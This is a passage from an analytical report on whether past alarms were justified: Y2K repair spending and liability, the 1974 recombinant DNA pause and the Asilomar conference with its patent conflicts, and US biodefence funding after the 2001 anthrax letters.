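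One explanation for the quiet outcome in unprepared countries is that they depended less on computers. Koskinen gave this explanation for developing countries in an interview published as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). It is plausible for those countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that, on the standard account, countries still running old mainframe software should have suffered most.

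A better reply is that Italy was not really unprepared. Guenier, in *Y2K aftermath*, notes that large Italian and Spanish corporations did not ignore the problem, even though their governments said less about it. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, which had warned travellers away from Italy, so he had a reason to find hidden Italian repairs. But IDC's figures offer some independent support, putting Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The real gap was probably wider, because the Americans had started earlier and these figures cover only one year. Still, Quiggin himself says that Italy repaired critical systems and left most of the rest, which is close to the policy he recommends. Italy is therefore much stronger evidence for a cheaper programme than for having none.

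Repairs also spread from the prepared to the unprepared. The Conversation argues that software makers sent their patches worldwide, protecting customers who had done nothing. Quiggin objects that this hardly fits the official advice that every organisation must check its own devices one by one, and asks why Australia did not wait and copy others as Italy did. These are good criticisms of the advice, but the comparison is still flawed because the supposedly unprepared places received many of the repairs anyway. It can measure the value of an organisation's own extra checking once manufacturers and large companies had done theirs, but not the value of the whole worldwide effort.

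Late starters had another advantage in the price of repairs. In 1996 analysts put it at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected more than $4 by 1998. According to Thomas, it instead fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved, although Young found that such tools often disappointed and left more to do by hand. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Many places set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, or kept extra staff ready to run things manually.

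The committee also suspected that countries hid failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had found many there. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said that people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Countries could have hidden many small faults, but hardly a national power cut.

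### Faults that people found, and faults they missed

The strongest evidence that the fault was real comes from tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. A Swedish nuclear operator ran a similar test in 1998, and the computers shut the reactor down. Thomas's own consultants found an error on BP's oil platforms that BP said justified its entire Y2K programme.

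Many of Thomas's examples come from press reports or from people he worked with, and dramatic failures were more likely to be retold. Systematic tests suggest a smaller problem. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates. About 4% of those, or roughly three, had a fault. Kraft still treated every controller as critical, because one fault could force the company to stop a production line and destroy the food.

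Some faults survived into 2000. American officials dealt with late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a 100-year film rental. Fixing systems only after they fail works very well for mistakes like that one, because they are obvious and nobody pays the bill.

In the worst British case, PathLAN, a laboratory system in nine hospitals, calculated mothers' ages wrongly from January 2000. It used those ages to assess the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Because the system kept running, nobody knew about the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome. Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure in time, and a wrong but plausible number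 may go unnoticed for months.

Repairs could do harm as well. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas also describes an Australian utility that botched the installation of a replacement system, could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government.

### Which systems the comparison covers

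The comparison is fair only where the unprepared faced the same danger as the prepared and actually went without repairs. This was true of only some kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Was there an unprepared group? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| PCs and bought-in software at small firms and schools | Yes, a large one, though makers' patches reached many of them | Most could safely have waited |
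| Embedded chips | Yes, since few countries checked them thoroughly | The forecasts were far too high |
| Power, telephones and transport in countries that started late | Partly, because many made late repairs or had manual backup | A cheaper, later programme could work |
| Large old systems at banks, insurers and government offices | Hardly any | No comparison is possible; tests found many faults |

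Quiggin has always made an exception for critical systems. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, he accepts that the repair effort was a success for programmers in large organisations whose essential systems needed correct dates. His doubts were about places like the government body on whose board he sat, which mostly produced reports but was still advised to check its microwave ovens.

The remaining disagreement is about ordinary but important calculations, like taxes, pensions and bills. Quiggin thinks these go wrong all the time for many reasons and that people can correct them afterwards. A software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems replied under his article that some failures cause a backlog, and that blood samples spoil while someone looks for the bug. Whether later correction would have been enough probably depends on how many such systems would have failed in the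 same week, and the unprepared countries provide no evidence of that.

### Real fault, questionable bill

Recent historians have mostly argued that the Y2K work doesn't deserve its reputation as a joke. Dylan Mulvin treats Y2K as "a major repair event", in the words of the Berkman Klein Center (2017), which also credits the episode with teaching the public and policymakers about fragile technology. In KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), Zachary Loeb recalls groups who prepared by stocking food banks and getting to know their neighbours, neither of which made anyone much money. These accounts correct the idea that Y2K was a hoax, but the repairs may still have cost too much.

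Guenier compares the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets when the house does not burn down, but the comparison leaves out the price. If a house worth £200,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is £200 a year. A cautious owner might reasonably pay £300 for cover, but £5,000 would be too much, even though the risk of fire is real. Guenier conceded that "perhaps companies did spend too much".

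Estimates of the waste vary widely. In January 2000, IDC put the worldwide excess at $66–76 billion, according to Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*. This included $40–50 billion in unnecessary repairs, about $20 billion in contingency planning and $6.5 billion in pay for extra staff at the new year. John Gantz, who led the analysis, called the overspending on repairs and contingency planning a "hype tax" and blamed politicians, the media and consultants. The excess was between a fifth and a quarter of IDC's worldwide total of $320 billion, which implies that most of the spending was reasonable. Quiggin thinks most of it was unreasonable, while the columnist in the Communications of the ACM suspected that 99% of the money spent on repairs was well spent. None of them had a proper audit to work from, and the IDC figure is useful mainly because it comes from a firm that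 had advised the industry.

The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. It was partly judging its own work, since its report also listed its contributions to the success. Some officials were already doubtful by then. In March 1999 Australia's foreign ministry gave the cabinet an estimate that up to half of the world's governments and companies would suffer at least one critical failure. The Australian Treasury called the ministry's submission "overly pessimistic", according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. It expected only a small economic effect because firms knew the exact date of the problem and could plan around it. The Treasury's forecast was right, although treasuries also have an interest in spending less.

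It seems that big organisations with old software had to make repairs, and that the advice to everyone else was excessive by early 1999 and looked worse as the year went on. Yet Guenier knew of no major organisation that scaled down its project as it learned more. He took this as a sign that nobody could be sure of the outcome until the end. It could equally mean that nobody wanted to be responsible for stopping the checks.

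### What the fear of lawsuits added

Quiggin thinks the sellers' interests explain little of the spending. In his view, they amplified an existing worry, and the buyers had their own reasons to overspend. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if all went well and could lose a career if anything broke, while recommending that everything be checked was safe either way. Because of the prevention paradox, a quiet January would look like success rather than evidence that the checks had been unnecessary.

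Legal liability made this imbalance worse. By 1998 the fault was common knowledge, and a company that had ignored it would look terrible to a jury. FindLaw's *Countdown to 2000* warned companies that knowing about the problem could itself affect their insurance cover and legal claims. According to Young, some firms started work only when their directors discovered they could be personally liable, and one of his employer's clients wrote Y2K test dates into its contract. Auditors applied similar pressure. By 1997 most had told clients they would need assurance about critical systems before they could approve the accounts.

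Some of the resulting work protected companies from blame without making any computer safer. Anderson describes an "enormous paperchase" in which organisations wrote to their suppliers for reassurance and got back letters that lawyers had drafted to promise nothing. Hundreds of British hospitals and research institutes had to send the same questions to the same manufacturers because the government's Medical Devices Agency had declined to collect the answers in one place.

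Lawyers disagreed about how great the threat of litigation was. Kaner (1998), in *Y2K, How Can I Sue Thee?*, reported that some expected virtually no lawsuits. Others hoped for a trillion-dollar dispute over insurance, according to the Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*. Congress limited the lawsuits in the Y2K Act of July 1999, which Mulvin (2020), in *Distributing liability*, describes as a major but temporary change to American liability law. By then companies had planned or finished most of their repairs. Legislators had also wanted businesses to keep some fear of being sued. A newsletter in the files of the Alaska Legislature quotes Bennett's argument that "the best deterrent to Y2K litigation is Y2K remediation", and that no law should give businesses an excuse to stop repairs.

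Quiggin also notes that the heaviest spenders were English-speaking countries where people often sue for damages, which he takes as evidence that fear of liability drove the spending. He admits that these countries also share news and ideas quickly, which would produce the same pattern. Denmark and the Netherlands are harder for his theory to explain. Neither has that legal tradition, but the Senate committee reported that some analysts believed both had spent about as much per person as the United States. Liability probably raised spending in America, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

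Nobody has worked out how much benefit the preparation added. Australia's 17-page report on an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars of spending contained no analysis of costs and benefits. Quiggin argues that because nobody had opposed the policy, nobody had much reason to check afterwards whether it had been worth the money.

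## Letters, records and recollections: the recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with it, in case someone accidentally created a dangerous microbe. The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume work under safety rules. Nobody has since traced any public health harm to the technique.

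Unlike the antivirus companies and Year 2000 consultants, who wanted people to buy something, the biologists who called for the recombinant DNA pause wanted people to stop certain experiments. Several of them had to stop too, which looks like a statement against interest. Critics reply that the biologists gained the power to write their own rules, which was worth more to them than a few months of research. The evidence about their motives comes mostly from letters, tape recordings and interviews.

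### The feared accident

Bacteria carry small rings of DNA called plasmids, which they can pass to one another. In 1972 researchers found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. A researcher can cut open a plasmid, add a cut piece of foreign DNA, seal the joins with a second enzyme and put the ring back into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign piece too.

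The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. One of the first pieces of DNA anyone wanted to put into it came from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. People feared that bacteria carrying SV40 genes would escape, settle in human intestines and spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. They also worried about bacteria that could make toxins or resist antibiotics.

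Several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and by 1973 there was no sign that their cancer rates had changed, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). But viruses did get out of test tubes. When the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had his laboratory staff tested in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though none was ill.

### From a phone call to a worldwide pause

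In 1971 Berg was planning to join SV40 to bacterial DNA, and his graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the joined DNA in *E. coli*. She described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

Berg was annoyed and argued back. But he consulted other scientists, found that most disliked the idea, and put off that part of the work in the autumn. Mertz gave it up too. In June 1972 she made the hybrid rings by a new and much easier method. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, someone asked her at a meeting that August whether she had tried them in bacteria, and she replied that she had sterilised them instead because of the possible hazard. Yi's history is one of several published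 for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and grown the result in *E. coli*. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and also voted to publish their request. The academy put Berg in charge. He gathered a small group in April 1974, and they wrote the letter that appeared in July.

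Berg's group asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strains did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" a third kind, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. David Baltimore, a member of the group, later explained that the arguments about this kind were vaguer and that a stronger position might have lost them support. In the same letter, the group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

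*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed the pause, including scientists who thought it unnecessary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the study to compare the episode with preparations for AI.

### Four days in February 1975

Berg drew up the final guest list for Asilomar, with about 90 Americans and 60 people from other countries. He also invited 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses. He reminded the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

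One working group presented a long list of restrictions on plasmid research. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they probably had too little. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, then called for the pause to end without the group's proposed restrictions. He had signed the July letter, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, stood up at once to ask what had changed in six months.

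On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public and the government would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin explained how the courts might hold them liable if anyone was hurt, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final word on safety in their laboratories. Dworkin recalled that the scientists found points elementary to any lawyer "novel, shocking and frightening". According to Berg, the session changed the outcome of the meeting, because people who had thought the risks were minor now agreed that they could not leave without recommending something.

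The organisers spent the night writing a statement. One of them later admitted that they had decided not to allow a vote on it "because we thought we would be voted down." But in the morning Sydney Brenner, himself an organiser, asked for a show of hands on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Almost everyone agreed. Around noon Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording, and four or five people voted against the statement.

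### Containment, guidelines and the bills that failed

The statement matched experiments to levels of containment and deferred the most dangerous experiments. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Its simplest form required researchers to stop sucking up cultures by mouth through a glass tube, a habit that horrified people used to handling dangerous germs. The strictest form required maximum-security laboratories, later known as P4, which few institutions had.

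Biological containment, which Brenner championed, means using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama disabled some of *E. coli*'s genes so that it needed a nutrient that only the laboratory supplied. Combining physical and biological barriers should greatly reduce the risk. If one bacterium in a million got out, and one escaped bacterium in a million survived, only one in a trillion would do both. That calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently.

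An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines bound anyone with NIH funding, which Baltimore estimated made up more than 90% of research money. Companies were free to ignore them, but Berg thought companies followed them more carefully than universities did, because neighbours might otherwise have shut the companies down.

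Outsiders were less satisfied. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for three months, later extended to six, and appointed a review board of residents that included a nun and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city wrote the NIH guidelines into local law on its advice. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces the long legacy of such debates for the biotechnology industry around Boston.

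In Congress, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, mostly non-scientists, to license laboratories. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a Distillations magazine article about Berg, counts 16 bills by 1978. None became law, and at the end of 1978 the NIH began to relax its rules substantially.

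### Two accounts of the same events

In Berg's account, the alarm came from the people with the most to lose from it. He wrote in 2004 that they "had every incentive to be left free to pursue their dream" and that their openness won the public's trust. Fredrickson directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, so he was partly defending his own work when he called the agreement a "difficult and commendable achievement". He adds that by restricting themselves, the scientists endangered the freedom their research depended on.

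Several of the scientists involved gave up research or time. Baltimore set aside studies of polio, and Curtiss promised to stop experiments he had already begun. Watson remembered spending a couple of years thinking "about regulations, not about science". Mertz may have given up the most, because she had a good chance of being the first to clone a gene. Cohen and Boyer did it instead, and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then helped them clone frog DNA.

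But some people had little to lose by raising the alarm. Pollack admitted that he "could afford to be worried" because he didn't use the technique, and that otherwise he would probably have found a reason not to worry. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, and it means that self-interest discouraged alarm in anyone doing such experiments.

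The critics care less about why the scientists spoke up than about who then decided what to do. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the scientists narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, so everyone else had to defer to them. The agenda covered laboratory accidents but left out ethics, weapons, patents and the release of modified crops. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy in 1982, objected that most participants came from fields that would benefit from the research. He thought the organisers could have invited more health scientists and some environmentalists, but that they feared losing control of the issues.

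The historian Susan Wright goes further, describing Asilomar as "an inherently political event" that the organisers designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. Her description is quoted in *spineless again*, a blog post by the campaign group Biosafety Now. Yi counts the historian Charles Weiner among those who fault the meeting for leaving out wider ethical and social questions. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has led to distrust in the long run.

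Some biologists said much the same at the time. On the third morning at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signatories, who included the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, did not believe molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a way to take part. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but did not. He wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controlled the direction of research.

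Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The meeting was not literally private, since 16 reporters attended, but they could publish only once it was over, so nobody outside could respond before the vote. Jasanoff and her co-authors add in Issues in Science and Technology that the people who drafted the rules had the most to gain from lenient ones, an objection that applies whether or not the meeting was private.

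Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to questions scientists could answer. They point out that later conferences on stem cells made no progress because people disagreed about religion and ethics. This explains well how the participants reached agreement in four days, but it hardly answers the critics, who think some of the excluded questions mattered more. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that the organisers of an anniversary meeting in February 2025 invited a wider group of 300 people from six continents to Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology.

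### When people began to talk about legislation

The most damaging version of the criticism is that the scientists regulated themselves mainly to stop the government from regulating them. We can partly test this by checking when people first mentioned outside control.

| Date | What people said about outside control |
|---|---|
| 1971 to early 1974 | Pollack, Mertz and the scientists at the 1973 conference spoke of danger to laboratory workers and the public, with little or no mention of laws |
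| July 1974 | Berg's group asked the NIH to write guidelines |
| Between the letter and the meeting | Irving Crawford, a critic, called the letter and the planned meeting "an open invitation" to a bureaucracy |
| February 1975 | The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that proposals would end up "crystallizing into legislation"; Brenner warned that the government would step in if scientists did nothing; the lawyers spoke about liability |
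| 1976 | Singer wrote: "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation" |
| 1977–78 | Berg testified and wrote letters against bills in Congress and California |

The earliest hint of a political threat that Distillations mentions is an article in *Science*, from around the time of the July letter, which warned that research could be curtailed if the public came to doubt that scientists were responsible. Fear of legislation therefore poorly explains Pollack's call in 1971, when few people outside the field had heard of the technique. The alarm itself created much of the political threat, so anyone who mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to keep quiet, as Crawford saw.

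The same fear explains much of what happened at Asilomar. Fredrickson says the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. Afterwards Richard Novick, who chaired the plasmid group, wanted its report published in full. The organisers refused because it might look like a minority report, and Krimsky connects their refusal with Baltimore's warning about what would follow a failure to agree. Boyer, who was at the meeting, thought the attempt to avoid government regulation looked "self-serving". A legal commentator whom Grace quotes argued in 1985 that a real concern for safety had gradually become a "legalistic and somewhat transparent shield" against government regulation, and the dates fit that description well.

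One detail in Wright's favour is that the scientists chose their own funder as regulator when they turned to the NIH in July 1974. The NIH already relied on panels of scientists to judge research proposals, so the group had secured a leading say in the rules before anyone introduced a bill. The request alone does not establish their motive, since they may have wanted that influence, but they may also have chosen the NIH because they knew it well and it could enforce rules by withholding grants.

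If the biologists gained anything from the episode, it was mostly through the remedy, and they nearly lost control of that too. By 1977 Berg was telling a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Raising the alarm would have been a very risky way to keep politicians out of the laboratory.

### The patent and the race for insulin

Some of the scientists also had a financial interest, and most people at Asilomar did not know about it. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed patents for Stanford, read a newspaper article about the frog experiment. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should patent the method. Cohen filed the internal paperwork on 24 June, a month before the letter calling for a pause appeared with his and Boyer's names on it. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the pause.

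Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to the invention, and in January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg about it. On 10 February, two weeks before the meeting, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on discussions with the university's biochemists, who were worried about "the perception of Stanford's motives" in seeking a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg said nothing publicly. According to Yi, the historian Matthew Cobb argues that Berg feared the news would derail the discussion of safety. A column in the South Seattle Emerald, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), says the news would have made it look as if the researchers wanted rules of any kind so that the pause could end and the patent could start earning money.

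The episode is hard to describe as strategic alarm. Berg, who led the call for a pause, had doubts about patenting academic work and was not named as an inventor on this patent. Cohen was named, but he voted against the Asilomar statement. Stanford's lawyer said at the time that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally, and a pause could only delay the research that would make the patent valuable. The patent still created a conflict of interest in the Institute of Medicine's sense, and the participants had good reason to want to know about it.

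Stanford later presented the patent as a safety measure, since the university could require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Reimers had already conceded in a letter to the NIH that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists. That safeguard was not always reliable. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February, kept working with the results into March, and eventually destroyed them. Earlier, from 1972, the NIH had asked researchers who wanted certain hybrid viruses to sign a promise to take precautions, and a number of them broke it.

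Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make drugs with the new technique. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with natural human genes, which held back his rivals. Boyer avoided this requirement by paying chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the rules did not cover. Genentech produced insulin from bacteria in 1978 and signed a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly. Yi suggests that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. Boyer had signed the 1974 letter and profited from the rules that followed, though he can hardly have planned this before his company existed.

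Berg came to believe that the bills in Congress also failed because of money. In his telling, opposition to the research disappeared once Genentech had shown that there was an industry to protect. Genentech's first successes fit the dates better than its founding, which cannot be the whole explanation because Ottinger introduced his bill the following year. The company announced in December 1977 that bacteria had made a human hormone, and insulin followed within a year. On this account, commercial interest helped end the alarm, though it played no visible part in starting it.

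### Whether the danger was real, and whether anyone could have known

Watson soon regretted signing the letter and later called the pause "a silly emotional response". In 1979 he wrote that he would not "spend a penny" on finding out whether the feared diseases existed. He ran a laboratory that the rules affected, so he was no more disinterested in changing his mind than the signers had been in raising the alarm, but his later view of the danger was closer to the truth.

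Grace concludes that the hazards the meeting set out to prevent "appear to have been close to non-existent". Berg estimated in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. Most experiments were free of regulation by 1995, and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools, which weakens the objection that the rules themselves prevented harm (the prevention paradox). The biological barrier was also weaker than people believed. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues found much later that disabled *E. coli* can live on nutrients from wild *E. coli* that have burst. Escaped bacteria tend to end up in sewers and intestines, where wild *E. coli* live, so the physical and biological barriers did not fail independently. Researchers had dropped some precautions and others had never worked properly, yet still nothing happened. Like the untreated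 places in the calculation at the start of this report, this counts heavily against the danger.

This verdict covers accidents with ordinary experiments, not deliberate misuse. Church thinks making something dangerous by mistake is possible but very unlikely, and mentions a mousepox virus that became more harmful when its makers expected the opposite. Soviet scientists did use recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, a subject that Baltimore had excluded from discussion on the first morning at Asilomar.

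Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have recognized the evidence for safety. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, argued to Berg that hybrids made in laboratories would die out, leaving only laboratory workers at risk. Bacteria pick up foreign DNA all the time in nature, he reasoned, so any hybrid that gave them an advantage would already be widespread. Ephraim Anderson and a colleague presented evidence at Asilomar that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Berg says that many of his colleagues now think the answer was available at the time.

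Grace notes, however, that scientists did not yet know how often DNA moves between different organisms in nature, so Davis's premise was plausible but unproven. The astronomer Martin Rees also thinks the risk was uncertain at the time. Berg recalled that most of his committee thought there was "little or no risk", but none of them could say it was zero. The organisers had said only that the risk was small and unknown, so a long run without accidents does not prove them wrong.

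The choice of participants may have been part of the problem. Boyer remembered that they went in "not knowing much about microbiology, infectious diseases and so on". Specialists did not dismiss the idea that the laboratory strain could become a dangerous gut germ until a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Critics usually suspect that the narrow guest list made the meeting too lenient, but it may also have made the danger look greater than it was, because more experts on infection could have offered reassurance sooner.

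The rules also might not have helped if the danger had been real. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

### What letters and memories can show about motive

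People's memories of the episode differ even about simple facts. Cohen recalled seeing only Watson and Lederberg vote with him against the statement. Fredrickson, who had access to the original tapes and interviewed participants around 1990, found two more people who said they had voted no, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. By then the danger had come to look exaggerated, and having opposed the statement was something to be proud of. The extra votes may well be genuine, since an observer at the time counted about four, but the discrepancy shows why later accounts of motive need to be read with care.

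Documents from the time can be just as biased by self-interest. In his patent disclosure of June 1974, Cohen traced the invention to a conversation with Boyer in Hawaii in November 1972. A microbiologist who had been there confirmed this in a 1982 declaration for the patent. The idea's origin mattered because it helped determine who counted as an inventor. Helling thought any fair list would also include himself, Morrow, Mertz and her collaborator Ronald Davis.

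Private letters reveal more when they differ from what the writer said in public. At a symposium in June 1976, Cohen defended the patent as a way to keep the research safe, but a few days later he told Reimers that he would not object if Stanford dropped it. He evidently cared less about the patent than his critics supposed, and perhaps less about its value for safety than he had claimed.

The same people could also be both fearful and ambitious. Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that the organisers had called the meeting because of the dangers, but that most of the scientists there were "worked up" about how exciting the research would be. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as both excited by the possibilities and terrified of accidentally creating a disease.

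The clearest evidence of sincerity comes from what people gave up before they could gain any public credit. Mertz said in an interview in the 1970s that she did not want to be responsible for even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of doing serious harm. By then she had already destroyed her hybrid DNA and changed the subject of her doctorate, which makes her statement more credible than it sounds. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a little-known virologist at the NIH, refused to share his hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions, and Watson threatened to report him to Congress. At Asilomar, Lewis alone wrote a minority report asking his colleagues to wait for safer methods before they put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

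## Budgets, contracts and threat assessments: bioterrorism warnings after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Over the next ten years the US government spent about $60 billion on biodefence, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

Much of the intelligence on bioterrorism is still secret, unlike the letters from Asilomar. But agencies publish their budgets, and listed companies must report their contracts and directors' pay.

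### Warnings before the letters

Officials had reasons to worry in the 1990s. Cole (2005) recalls in *The problem of biological weapons* that President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had made tons of forbidden biological agents. Iraq later admitted to a larger arsenal than it had declared. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had also released a strain of anthrax that harmed nobody. Ken Alibek, a former director of the Soviet weapons programme, published a book about it that drew wide attention to bioterrorism. In 1998 President Clinton announced a $420 million plan to stockpile antibiotics and vaccines, according to Columbia University's *The demon in the freezer?*.

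Milton Leitenberg, a University of Maryland researcher who had studied biological weapons for decades, argues in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that once people called every possible use of these weapons "bioterrorism", they found it easy to credit terrorists with the abilities of states. The common slogan was that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. Yet in 1999 Congress's auditors reported that nobody in the government had analysed which groups might attack, what they wanted and what they could do.

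Some figures also became larger as people repeated them. In 2005 Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, said that the Soviet Union had stockpiled 5,000 tons of anthrax a year. Alibek was the only source for the size of the stockpile, and according to Leitenberg he had never put it above 200 tons in total. Soviet factories could have made roughly 5,000 tons in a year if a war had started. Frist may have confused the two figures, as newspapers had confused companies with computers in their coverage of the Michelangelo virus.

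### Counting the money

Published totals for biodefence spending differ considerably, mainly because analysts disagree about what to include. The broadest count here comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The civilian count comes from a long-running series of articles, which Sell and Watson later continued in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013).

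| What the total covers | Fiscal year 2001 | Fiscal year 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| The health department alone | $0.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Civilian programmes in all departments | $0.4 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Civilian, military and postal programmes | $1.3 billion | $9.5 billion |

The two wider counts agree closely once their definitions match. Subtracting $734 million for the Defense Department and $175 million for the Postal Service from the widest 2001 total leaves $418 million, compared with $414 million in the civilian series. Excluding the same two agencies from the 2005 total leaves $7.67 billion, compared with $7.65 billion in the civilian series.

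The measured growth still depends on the definition of spending. Civilian spending grew about eighteenfold in four years, while the widest total grew about sevenfold and had already reached $5 billion in 2002. The 2005 figures include about $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines over several years. Without it, the widest total grew about fivefold.

Much of this money also served purposes other than biodefence. Sell and Watson count $24.4 billion in civilian funding from 2001 to 2005, but only $6.4 billion of it paid for programmes devoted solely to biodefence. The rest included hospital preparedness and basic research on infection. Sell and Watson worked at a Pittsburgh centre whose former head, Tara O'Toole, was one of the most prominent people warning of bioterrorism, so they had some interest in showing that the money was broadly useful. If they are right,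 the public benefited more from the spending than the word "biodefence" suggests. But health officials who were not especially worried about terrorism also had a reason to welcome the alarm, because it brought funding for work they already wanted to do.

### Who received it

The biggest beneficiary in medical research was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.66 billion in 2005, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Much of that money went to universities. Before 2001, perhaps several hundred scientists worked with the organisms that the government now restricts. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* reports that nearly 15,000 scientists at 399 institutions had permission to do so by August 2008.

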